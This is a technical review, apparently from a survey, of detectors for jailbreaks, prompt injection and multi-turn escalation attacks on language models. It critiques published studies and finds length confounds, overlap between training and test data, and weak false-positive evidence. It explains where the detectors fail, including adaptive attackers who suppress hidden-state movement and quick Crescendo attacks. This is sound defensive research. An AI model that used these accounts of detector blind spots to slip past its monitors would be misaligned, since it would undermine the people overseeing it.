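Some harmless prompts sound harmful, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" or a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. These prompts are a severe test for any detector that has learned to associate certain words with danger.

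Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly. They then tested the detectors on 500 jailbreaks, all GCG attacks, and 500 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench, with Llama 2 7B as the target model. Among the competing detectors, SmoothLLM makes small random changes to a prompt and checks how the model's answers vary, and SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt. The others inspect the target model's gradients or hidden states.

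The last two columns show what happened when Zhang and colleagues added harmless OR-Bench prompts to the competitors' training data.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positives, ordinary | False positives, alarming words | Detection rate, extra training | False positives, alarming words, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
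| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |

The extra training matters because 200 of the new detector's 800 benign references were OR-Bench prompts, while the competitors' original results come from detectors without that training. Even with the extra training, no competitor matched the new detector on both detection and false alarms, though SmoothLLM came close without it.

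SmoothLLM's result is hard to reconcile with another in the same study. A detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 6% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.94, or 0.89. Yet Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.55 for SmoothLLM against GCG on Llama 2. That test used different benign prompts, including real users' messages from the ToxicChat collection. If this difference explains the gap, SmoothLLM's low false-positive rate on Dolly is very weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag real users' messages.

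The 2% figure also depends on which prompts were tested. Zhang and colleagues left out OR-Bench prompts that the target model refused, reasoning that a detector reading the model's hidden states can't classify a prompt as harmless if the model itself treats it as harmful. That is reasonable, and the users would have received a refusal anyway. But it removes the most confusing cases, so the rate for all harmless prompts with alarming words could be higher.

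The reference and test prompts also shared sources. Dolly supplied both 300 of the benign references and the ordinary test prompts, and OR-Bench supplied the alarming prompts in both sets. AdvBench supplied 100 of the harmful references and the request inside every jailbreak, so some attacks may have contained a request already in the reference set. An operator's users won't write prompts that match the reference set so closely.

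### Other attacks and stricter thresholds

Against ten kinds of attack on four models, the detector's average AUROC was 0.94, and it had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations. Its lowest score was 0.835, for an attack that combines handwritten templates with random search. Its scores varied much less than the competitors' did. However, all ten attacks fit into a single prompt, so none of them is an escalation attack.

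These are the detection rates against GCG at several false-positive rates:

| False-positive rate | Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | HiddenDetect | HSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 88% | 43% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 31% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% | 12% |

The detector performs well down to a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but loses most of its detections by 0.1%. Even 0.1% would mean a thousand false alarms per million harmless prompts. The 0.1% result in the last row is also uncertain, because 0.1% of the 500 benign test prompts is half a prompt, so one or two unusual prompts could decide it.

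The results also depend on the settings. On three attacks against Llama 2, the average AUROC was 0.938 with an isolation forest, 0.878 with a one-class support vector machine and 0.814 with principal component analysis, another common anomaly detector. Using 200 references of each kind instead of 800 lowered the average to 0.838, and using 1,600 lowered it to 0.906. When Zhang and colleagues took the benign references from one collection and the harmful ones from another, the average across several pairs of collections was 0.880. They adopted the settings that did best in these comparisons, which an operator with no attacks to test on couldn't have identified.

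Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who know how it works. It caught 76% of their attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, at false-positive rates of 5% and 4%. Four earlier detectors, each facing attacks tailored to it, caught between 0% and 28%. On Llama 2, 17% of attempts both got a harmful answer and escaped detection, compared with an average of 60% for the earlier detectors. On Vicuna, the figures were 13% and 88%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak among benign neighbours at every layer.

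### Why the layers might differ

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) provides independent evidence that the effects of a jailbreak vary from layer to layer. It compares the size of hidden states for benign and jailbreak prompts and finds consistent differences concentrated in particular parts of the model. This supports the decision to use many layers instead of picking one in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the deeper half of the layers worked better than the shallower half, and all the layers together worked best.

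Their explanation, that a harmful request and its disguise compete inside the model, is less certain. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which tracks next-token uncertainty at a model's intermediate layers, leaves open which internal signals encode harmful intent and how they change with depth. The detector can work even if the explanation is wrong, as long as the ranks of future jailbreaks keep differing from those of benign prompts. But it is harder to be confident that they will without knowing why they differ now.

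An operator could give the detector a whole conversation, so that the hidden states of the last message reflect the earlier turns. But the reference prompts are single requests, so a harmless 20-turn conversation might have unusual ranks simply because it is a conversation. Another option is to monitor hidden states while the model writes its reply, as *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does.

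### Clusters and holes

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. The algorithm starts with separate points and gradually raises a distance, ε. It joins any two points within ε of each other and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all within ε of one another. As ε rises, clusters merge, and loops form and then fill in.

A barcode records these events with one bar for each cluster or loop. The bar starts at the value of ε where the feature appears and ends where it disappears, so a long bar represents a feature that persists over a wide range of scales.

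Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four clusters at ε = 0. At ε = 1 the sides appear and connect the points into one cluster, so three cluster bars end. The sides also enclose a hole, so a loop bar starts. At ε = √2 (about 1.41) the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square and the loop bar ends. With one corner missing, there would be no loop bar, because the remaining three points would form a filled triangle as soon as their longest side appeared.

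Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this method to prompt injection in six open-weight models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each input combined a user's request with a retrieved text, and in the "poisoned" inputs that text contained a hidden instruction. For each layer they studied, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of clean inputs and 64 of poisoned inputs, with 4,096 inputs in each sample. They computed one barcode for each sample and summarised it in 41 numbers, such as the number of loops and the average length of the loop bars.

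In all six models, clusters merged at larger distances in poisoned samples. There were usually fewer loops, and they lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", meaning that the overall shape was simpler, although the points themselves were more spread out. The drop in the number of loops reversed in the last layer of the smallest model, Phi-3 mini, and the change had no clear direction in the largest, Llama 3 70B.

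A simple classifier trained on these summaries separated clean from poisoned samples perfectly, in every model and at every layer tested. Each sample is a group of inputs, so this result does not show that the classifier can flag a single prompt. To use it as it stands, an operator would need thousands of inputs already sorted into two groups, one of them entirely poisoned. Smaller groups can work, and samples of 100 were enough in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B. But one poisoned input among 99 clean ones would probably leave most of the summary almost unchanged.

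The perfect score has its own weakness, because the test samples must have shared many inputs with the training samples. Drawing 64 samples of 4,096 takes 262,144 inputs, but the whole collection has only about 62,000, clean and poisoned together, so the same inputs must have been drawn repeatedly.

Fay and colleagues found that a much simpler method, a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states, classified individual inputs with at least 99.5% accuracy at every layer they tested in Mistral 7B. They present barcodes mainly as a way to understand how the two groups differ, and analysing attacks in bulk suits that purpose.

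Fay and colleagues also computed a barcode for a single input. They plotted each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations at one layer and the next. Neurons that hardly change lie near the diagonal, while those that change a lot lie away from it and can form loops. In Mistral 7B, the shapes for clean inputs started out more complex than those for poisoned inputs but became simpler in deeper layers, while the shapes for poisoned inputs became more complex. The two groups diverged at around layer 12. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, which suggests that it comes from how particular neurons change between layers.

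This version could in principle score a single prompt, but the published results are averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs. Two groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily, so these results give no detection rate or false-positive rate.

Fay and colleagues suggest that an operator without labels could find the most informative layers by picking those where a barcode measure varies most across all inputs. For the total length of the loop bars, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the difference between clean and poisoned inputs. But half of their inputs were poisoned. If the averages of two groups differ by Δ and a share p of the inputs are attacks, the difference adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the overall variance. That is 0.25Δ² when half the inputs are attacks, but only about 0.001Δ² when one in a thousand is. On ordinary traffic, the layers with the most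 variation would mostly be those where harmless inputs differ most from each other.

### Local intrinsic dimension

A cloud of points can have a much lower dimension than the number of coordinates each point has. Points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates each, but the wire is one-dimensional. Local intrinsic dimension measures the dimension around a single point by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. When the radius doubles, the number of neighbours roughly doubles on a line, quadruples on a flat sheet and grows eightfold in a solid block.

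Let F(r) be the probability that another point lies within distance r, and F′(r) its rate of growth. The local intrinsic dimension is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

r × F′(r) ÷ F(r)

If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this equals m. In practice, a detector estimates it from the distances to the k nearest neighbours. A simple estimate is

mean of the first k − 1 distances ÷ (k-th distance − that mean)

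With neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean of the first three is 2 and the estimate is 2 ÷ (4 − 2) = 1, the correct value for evenly spaced points on a line. With neighbours at 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10, the mean of the first three is 9 and the estimate is 9 ÷ (10 − 9) = 9. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away. Making all the distances ten times smaller would not change it, because it depends only on their relative sizes.

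Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, use this measure to detect adversarial prompts. They train a small neural network to recognise which of four benign collections a prompt comes from, then estimate the local intrinsic dimension around each prompt in that network's internal representation. The average dimension was 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for attacks. Because the detector uses its own small network, it doesn't need access to the hidden states of the model it protects.

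### Curvature

CurvaLID's other measure is a kind of curvature. In geometry, curvature is the rate at which a path changes direction as one moves along it, so a circle of radius R has curvature 1 ÷ R and a straight line has none. For two neighbouring words with vectors u and v, Yung and colleagues define

text curvature = θ ÷ (1 ÷ ‖u‖ + 1 ÷ ‖v‖)

where θ is the angle between the vectors and ‖u‖ is the length of u. They use the inverse lengths in place of distance travelled, on the hypothesis that longer vectors belong to words that carry more meaning.

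Text curvature uses the angle between word vectors, measured from the origin, so it can be above zero even when the path from word to word is straight. For example, three words at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) lie on a straight line, but the angle between the first two vectors is 18 degrees and their text curvature is about 0.28. The measure may still be useful, but it is less closely linked to geometry than its name implies.

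Across five sets of word vectors, text curvature in the small network's layers was at least 30% higher for attacks than for benign prompts. Before the network processed the word vectors, the difference was only about 10%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the network, which had learned to tell four particular collections apart.

### What CurvaLID can detect

CurvaLID scores single prompts. Its main version feeds both measures to a classifier trained on labelled attacks, but Yung and colleagues also replaced the classifier with anomaly detectors that don't train on attacks:

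| Final step | Trained on attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural classifier | yes | 100% | 1.6% |
| Local outlier factor | no | 84.0% | 4.7% |
| Isolation forest | no | 90.2% | 9.0% |

The anomaly detectors were tested on a wider range of attacks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the versions trained without attacks did clearly worse on both measures. A 9% false-positive rate would be unworkable for most services. The benign test prompts also came from the same four collections that the small network had learned to recognise.

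It isn't clear that the detector responds to harm. One of its four main attack collections, MathAttack, consists of maths problems reworded to make models get the answer wrong. These are harmless to answer and aren't jailbreaks. The detector's main version flagged all of them, along with every real jailbreak in the test. This suggests it recognises prompts unlike its benign collections, whatever their purpose.

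Prompt length is another possible explanation. Yung and colleagues tried a global measure of dimension, which assigns a single number to the whole cloud of words in a prompt. It mostly tracked length, with a correlation of 0.92, and did not separate attacks from benign prompts. To check that CurvaLID doesn't also depend on length, they removed every benign prompt shorter than the median of 106 characters, and accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. This is reassuring, but 106 characters is only a sentence or two, so matching benign prompts to attacks of the same length would be a better test.

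In another check, Yung and colleagues used two of the benign collections for training and the other two for testing. Overall accuracy was 98.2%, which is good evidence that the main version can accept some unfamiliar benign prompts. It is weaker evidence for the versions that don't train on attacks, because the main version did.

Yung and colleagues designed CurvaLID for attacks that fit into one prompt, and it has no access to earlier turns.

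## The path of a conversation

Detectors that score one prompt at a time are poorly suited to escalation attacks. The alternative is to measure the path a whole conversation takes from turn to turn. Someone steering a model towards a forbidden subject may leave a path with an unusual shape, even if no single turn is unusual.

### Measuring a path

Suppose a conversation has the points v₁, v₂, …, v_N. These are the basic measures:

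- **Step length** is the distance from one point to the next, ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖.
- **Path length** is the sum of all the step lengths.
- **Displacement** is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, ‖v_N − v₁‖.
- **Directness** is displacement divided by path length. It is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that ends where it began.
- **Acceleration** is the length of the latest step minus the length of the one before.

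Here are three paths in the plane. Every step has length 1, so acceleration is 0 throughout.

| Path | Path length | Displacement | Directness | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps straight ahead | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four steps back and forth | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eight steps straight ahead | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A conversation that moves four steps in one direction has the same path length as one that moves four steps back and forth and ends where it started. Path length also never shrinks, so a fixed threshold will flag almost any conversation that goes on long enough. Cumulative-sum tests are designed to avoid that problem, but they need a score that rises during an attack, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found no such rise in 6,000 monitored conversations.

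Dividing by the number of steps removes the doubling. Directness can also depend on length, though the example paths in the table are too tidy to show it. Suppose the messages are scattered at random, with every pair about the same distance s apart. The displacement is then about s however long the conversation lasts, while the path length is about (N − 1)s, so directness is about 1 ÷ (N − 1), or 0.25 after four steps and 0.125 after eight. Real conversations probably fall between a straight line and random scatter, so their directness will tend to drop as they get longer.

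None of these measures depends on where the path leads. If an encoder embeds each message separately, a conversation that moves from fertiliser to nerve agents has the same path length, displacement and directness as one with the same messages in reverse order.

### When the number of turns gives the answer away

A length confound is an apparent difference in the shape of conversations that is really a difference in their number of turns. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, provides an example. One of its defences is an anomaly detector that computes six features of a conversation, including the number of turns and the curvature of the embedding path, which is the average angle between consecutive steps.

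Patil computed each feature's mean and standard deviation over 150 benign conversations. The detector flags a conversation if any feature is more than two standard deviations above its mean. It caught 39 of 40 Crescendo-style attacks and all 30 attacks that drifted more slowly, and it flagged 10.7% of the benign conversations.

The benign conversations had 3 to 10 turns, the Crescendo-style attacks 10 to 15, and the slow ones 18 to 25. If the benign lengths were evenly spread, their mean was 6.5 turns and their standard deviation 2.3, so a detector using turn count alone would flag anything longer than 11 turns. It would catch every slow attack, whatever its shape, and many of the Crescendo-style ones, which averaged 11.6 turns. Patil credits the detector's success to curvature and to variation in a harmfulness score, but this test can't separate their effects from that of length. The thresholds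 and the false-positive rate also came from the same 150 conversations, so the rate could well be higher on new ones.

Real Crescendo attacks often finish in fewer than five turns. By CivicShield's standard, they would be unusually short, if anything.

### Successful and failed attacks

*PsychoPass*, by Muberra Ozmen and Subhabrata Majumdar, has the most careful measurement of the length confound. They ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, stopping each as soon as a language model judged it successful. Overall, 69.6% succeeded, with rates from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

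The trajectory has two points per turn, one for the user's message and one for the reply. Ozmen and Majumdar embedded the messages with a neural encoder and, separately, with a much simpler method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. They then computed the path measures and several time-series statistics, such as the longest stretch over which a coordinate never rises. They trained two simple classifiers on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

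The classifiers were trained on labelled outcomes to separate successful attacks from failed ones, so the results don't test a detector trained only on benign conversations. The data also contain no benign conversations, so the results don't measure how many ordinary users the classifiers would flag.

The AUROC was 0.991, but conversation length explains nearly all of it. Every failed attack lasted eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3, so a classifier could do almost perfectly by checking whether the attack had stopped early. Removing the number of turns from the features made practically no difference, because path length took its place. Eight turns have 15 steps between their 16 points, and 3.3 turns have about 5.6, so if the steps are the same size on average, a typical failed attack has a path about 2.7 times as long as a typical successful one.

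### Six turns each

To remove the confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the encoder and classifier. The best version detected 68% of the successful attacks, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the failed ones, which shows how weak the signal is. An operator would hardly mind flagging failed attacks, since they are still attacks.

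The six-turn set also leaves out most successes. The percentages imply that about 5,240 of the original attacks succeeded, but only about 640 lasted six turns. The missing 88% are the quick successes, which give an operator the least time to react. The result therefore applies to attacks that had not succeeded after five turns, and it doesn't show whether quicker attacks have a recognisable shape.

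Some of the 640 attacks succeeded on the sixth turn, so their last point is the harmful reply. The shorter prefixes in the next table avoid this problem because no attack in the set had succeeded by the fifth turn. The table gives AUROCs for one classifier, using the word-count embeddings, and for Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content.

| Turns kept | Path classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
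|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

About 61% of the time, an attack that will eventually succeed scores higher after two turns than one that will fail. This is better than chance and early enough to be useful. But the path might not reflect anything about the attacker. The results pool four target models with very different success rates, and the features include the shape of the models' replies, so a classifier could gain some of its advantage by recognising which model is answering.

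The comparison is weaker evidence against Llama Guard than it seems, because Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content. The test measures how well a classifier separates successful attacks from failed ones, so even a filter that flagged every attack would have an AUROC of 0.5. With four turns available, Llama Guard flagged about 9% of the successful attacks and about 9% of the failed ones, so it missed nearly all the attacks at that stage. The path classifier was trained to predict which attacks would succeed, but it has not been shown to distinguish any attacks from harmless conversations.

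The shape of a successful attack is also unclear. No family of features mattered consistently across both encoders and both classifiers. With word counts, the most useful features were long declines in a coordinate and the timing of unusually low values. With the neural encoder, path length remained the most useful feature even when conversations had equal numbers of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar treat the similar AUROCs from the two encoders as evidence of a fingerprint that doesn't depend on the encoder, but this is less convincing because different features produced them.

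### How much of the separation is length

*PsychoPass* estimates that length accounts for about 95% of the squared separation between successful and failed attacks. The calculation assumes that a score follows two bell curves with the same spread, one for each group, whose means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random score from one group and a random score from the other then has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

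AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If length and shape are also independent within each group, their squared separations add up:

d²(all features) = d²(length) + d²(shape)

The rest is arithmetic:

1. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = √2 × 2.37 = 3.35 for all features, and 3.35² is 11.22.
2. An AUROC of 0.700 corresponds to d = √2 × 0.524 = 0.74 for shape, and 0.74² is 0.55.
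3. Length gets the remainder, 11.22 − 0.55 = 10.67, which is 95.1% of the total.

The figure is a rough estimate. Starting from the lowest six-turn AUROC, 0.653, gives 97%. The two AUROCs come from different sets of attacks, and the failed attacks all lasted exactly eight turns, so their lengths don't follow a bell curve. The calculation also doesn't test its underlying model, because it obtains the contribution of length by subtraction. Ozmen and Majumdar acknowledge that a different turn limit would change the answer too. Still, no reasonable adjustment would make shape the main reason for the original 0.991.

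### Restless hidden states

*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion using hidden states. The method takes the target model's hidden state at the last token of each user message, after the model has processed the whole conversation so far. This gives one point per turn.

An attacker typically builds trust, changes direction and then escalates. Kulkarni argues that each change of phase moves the hidden state, so an attack should have a longer path than an ordinary conversation. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness". At each turn, the detector computes five measures:

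- the length of the latest step
- the cosine similarity of the latest two points, which is 1 if they lie in the same direction from the origin
- the path length so far
- the acceleration
- the average step length so far

If the first three steps have lengths 2, 2 and 5, the path length is 9, the acceleration is 3 and the average step is 3.

A classifier made of many decision trees takes these five numbers and the several thousand in the hidden state, and estimates the probability that the turn belongs to an attack. A probability above 0.5 on any single turn flags the conversation.

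A large language model wrote the 1,922 conversations used for training and testing, and labelled each message as benign, pivoting or adversarial. A pivoting message steers towards the harmful request without yet making it. The harmless conversations cover many of the same fields as the attacks, such as the security of power grids, so alarming vocabulary alone wouldn't separate the two.

On this synthetic data, a classifier given only the current hidden state detected 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five measures raised detection to 93.8%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The pattern recurred in four models with 24 billion to 70 billion parameters.

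Without the hidden state, however, the five measures detected 87% to 93% of attacks but also flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. The path is a poor detector on its own, but it is useful to a classifier that also has rough information about the conversation's subject.

Kulkarni also compared several detectors on a mixed test set of 1,797 synthetic and real conversations:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
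|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| LLM Guard | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.2% | 76.3% |
| Word counts, trained on the same data | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| Threshold on path length, no classifier | 99–100% | 29–62% |
| Hidden state and five measures, Qwen 2.5 32B | 89.4% | 2.4% |

The three commercial or open-source filters were at a disadvantage because they had no training on this kind of data. The result for the path-length threshold is more important because, of the methods compared here, it is the closest to a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It caught nearly all the attacks, but even in the best case it flagged 29% of harmless conversations. Reducing that rate to 2.4% required labelled training data.

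### From synthetic conversations to real ones

The real conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's chats with various language models. Kulkarni selected 2,000 in English with at least seven user messages. When trained only on synthetic data, the detector flagged 99.1% of the harmless ones, so the pattern it had learned to treat as restless was present in almost every ordinary conversation.

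Kulkarni then trained on a mixture of synthetic conversations, real ones and jailbreaks from SafeDialBench, a multi-turn benchmark. This produced the 89.4% detection rate for Qwen, with a false positive rate of 2.4%. For the other three models, detection rates were 85.3% to 87.7%, with false positive rates of 2.8% to 4.0%.

The detector caught only 47% to 71% of the attacks in real conversations. The overall rate is much higher because only 166 of the attacks in the test set came from real conversations, while another 200 came from SafeDialBench, and the detector caught 99% to 100% of those. But SafeDialBench contains no harmless conversations, so a classifier could score perfectly on it by learning to recognise the collection. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of training, the detector caught none of its attacks. When Kulkarni left out the real conversations instead, the detector flagged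 all of them, including the harmless ones.

A breakdown by source gives false-positive rates of 4.9% to 6.9% on the real conversations, with 52% to 58% of attacks detected. For Qwen, the breakdown implies an overall false-positive rate of at least 3.5%, but the published rate is 2.4%, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the detector.

Detection may have been weak on real conversations because many of them did not escalate. This data counts a conversation as an attack if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged any message in it. The first flagged message came 26% of the way through on average, compared with 81% in the synthetic attacks, so many of these users may have asked for something offensive near the start.

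The detectors did not transfer between models either, which is disappointing for measures as generic as step length and acceleration. When Kulkarni applied the five measures alone to a different model, the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 50%. Each new model therefore needs its own labelled conversations.

### Labels, early warning and evasion

The labels also have to be detailed. In one experiment, Kulkarni replaced the three labels with a single one for the whole conversation, so that every turn of an attack counted as adversarial. Detection on synthetic data rose to 100%, but false positives rose from between 0.5% and 2% to between 50% and 59%. This is probably because attacks open with innocent questions, and a classifier that learns to treat those as adversarial will flag innocent questions in harmless conversations too.

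Someone therefore has to mark where each attack begins to turn. In the synthetic data, the model that wrote the conversations also marked these points. Three other language models relabelled 50 of the conversations, and their agreement with the original labels was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 to 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Pivoting messages were the hardest to label.

Early warning depended heavily on how many messages the attacker spent pivoting. In the original synthetic attacks, which averaged 1.9 pivoting messages, the detector raised an alarm before the first adversarial message in only 22% to 26% of cases. Kulkarni then generated 329 conversations averaging 6.7 pivoting messages, and early detection rose to 66% to 83%. The average warning was still only 1.25 to 1.64 turns. An attacker who moves quickly gives the detector little to measure, because three turns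 contain only two steps.

Kulkarni also simulated an attacker who tries to suppress the movement of the hidden state. The simulation replaces each point v_t with a point closer to the previous one:

v′_t = (1 − α)v_t + αv_{t−1}

At α = 0 the hidden state's movement is unaltered, and at α = 1 the hidden state doesn't move. When Kulkarni altered only the adversarial turns, detection stayed above 50% until α reached 0.8 to 0.9. Kulkarni sees this as a dilemma for attackers, because if the hidden state barely moves, the attacker may have barely influenced it.

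That may be true, but the simulation edits the hidden states directly, so it doesn't test whether someone could write messages that succeed without moving those states much. It's also generous to the detector to count it as failing only when detection falls below 50%, since an attacker who can try repeatedly would benefit long before then. And the simulation edits only the adversarial turns, leaving the pivoting ones intact, so the detector may already have flagged the conversation before the suppression starts.

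### Restlessness, length and change of topic

Successful attacks have short paths in *PsychoPass*, because they stop early, while the attacks in *Latent Adversarial Detection* have long ones. A detector that flagged long paths would therefore flag the failed attacks in the *PsychoPass* data and miss the successful ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies use different kinds of points and different comparison groups, but they show that successful escalation doesn't always produce a long path.

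An early version of Kulkarni's detector included the turn's position in the conversation, which was the most important single feature in one analysis. Kulkarni removed it, and detection improved. However, two of the remaining measures together still contain the same information, because path length divided by average step length is exactly the number of steps so far. In the example with steps of 2, 2 and 5, it is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Decision trees can approximate that division, much as the classifiers in *PsychoPass* recovered the turn count from path length.

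Results on the real conversations suggest that the trained detector does more than count turns, though:

| Turns in conversation | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11 to 20 | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

False positives fall as conversations get longer, whereas they would rise if the detector were flagging conversations just for being long. Detection also falls in the longest conversations. Kulkarni suggests that harmless movement accumulates there and makes an attack less distinctive, as one would expect of path length. So length probably doesn't fully explain this detector's success. But the detector was trained on labelled real conversations and could use the hidden state, so the table doesn't show that restlessness alone would still detect attacks after controlling for length.

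Topic change is a more serious problem. A typical synthetic attack moves from delivery delays to falsified shipping documents, while a typical harmless conversation stays on the security of a power grid throughout. Matching the two sets by field doesn't control for how far each conversation moves between topics. Harmless conversations that change subject as often and as sharply as the attacks would provide that control, but Kulkarni leaves such topic-matched tests to future work. The 99.1% false-positive rate is consistent with the detector having learned to flag changes of subject, since real users often change subject, but it could also come from the difference between human-written and machine-written text.

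Ordinary conversations take varied paths. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) studied about 2,100 conversations between paid participants and an assistant. A model given only the shape of the embedding path and the timing of the turns, without the text, picked the conversation that the user had found more satisfying in 68.2% of pairs. A language model given the transcripts did so in 70.0%. Longer conversations tended to satisfy users less. Drifting away from the original goal predicted lower satisfaction in troubleshooting but had little predictive value in creative work, where people often want to explore. A detector fitted only to benign troubleshooting sessions might therefore flag many harmless creative conversations.

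*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) found that the shape of hidden-state paths also separates correct from incorrect attempts at ordinary agent tasks. An unusual path could therefore come from an attack or from the model making a mistake on an ordinary task.

Researchers could test for topic change directly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a study of debates between chatbots, subtracts the average embedding for each topic before comparing paths. Researchers could subtract the average for each message's own topic and measure how much movement remains. Subtracting a single average from the whole conversation would shift every point by the same amount and leave the path length unchanged. To control for conversation length, they could match benign conversations to attacks by number of turns, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) did.

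Equal length needn't be fatal if the detector knows which direction matters. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, studied attempts to extract private information from an AI agent, using attacks and benign conversations that all had 20 turns. They trained a classifier on labelled examples to find a direction w in the model's hidden states, then added up each step's movement along it. Because every intermediate point cancels out, the sum depends only on where the path starts and ends:

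(v₂ − v₁)·w + (v₃ − v₂)·w + … + (v_N − v_{N−1})·w = (v_N − v₁)·w

The score measures displacement in a chosen direction, w, so wandering does not increase it. If w points straight ahead, four steps forward score 4, and four steps alternating forward and back score 0.

Within three turns, the method caught every attack of the kind it was trained on, with few false alarms. However, the main experiment had only 80 conversations, half of which were used for training. With the threshold set at zero, the method also caught every Crescendo attack within five turns. When Das and Fioretto trained it on displacement from the start of the conversation instead of on individual steps, the results were nearly the same, with two missed Crescendo attacks and one fewer false alarm.

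Kulkarni, by contrast, found no consistent signal in the direction of movement. This may be partly because Kulkarni's attacks have many different aims, while those in the main *NeuroFilter* experiment all seek the same kind of private information. But the range of aims probably isn't the whole explanation. Das and Fioretto also used 450 attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, with aims from hate speech to criminal advice, and the best accuracy from a single direction learned from labelled examples was still above 90%. In the privacy experiments, the useful direction depended on the task. The direction for protecting a patient's records from an insurer was almost at right angles to the one for protecting a calendar from an interviewer, so an operator would need labelled attacks for each task.

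## Adding up weak signs of escalation

Das and Fioretto's method adds up how far a conversation moves in one direction. A detector can also add up any score that measures how suspicious each turn is. A message in an escalation attack may be only slightly more suspicious than an ordinary one, but a series of such messages can be good evidence of an attack.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a certain message feature is twice as common in attacks as in other conversations. One message with this feature raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is far too low to justify an alarm. Ten such messages double the odds ten times, raising the probability to about 51%.

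This calculation treats the messages as independent evidence, which they rarely are. A nurse who asks about overdoses will use alarming words in every message for the same innocent reason, so the tenth message adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Why an average doesn't work

One obvious way to combine the scores is a weighted average that gives later turns more weight. Let the scores be s₁, …, s_n, the positive weights w₁, …, w_n, and the highest score M. No score exceeds M, so

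(w₁s₁ + … + w_n s_n) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_n) ≤ (w₁M + … + w_n M) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_n) = M

If every turn has the same score, the average equals that score, however long the conversation is. Twenty turns at 0.5 average 0.5, the same as a single turn at 0.5, so any threshold on the average flags both conversations or neither.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes this problem with nine handwritten attacks. In five of them, every user message contained a suspicious phrase, yet their average scores were between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

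A plain sum has the opposite fault because, like path length, it never shrinks. If ordinary turns score 0.1 on average, a harmless conversation totals 2 after 20 turns.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published a way around both problems in 1954, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It subtracts a baseline from each score, usually the average score of ordinary turns, and adds up what is left. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

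G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + d_t)

Here d_t is the deviation of turn t from the baseline, and G starts at 0. The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a chosen level. The table shows two conversations with the alarm level set to 2.

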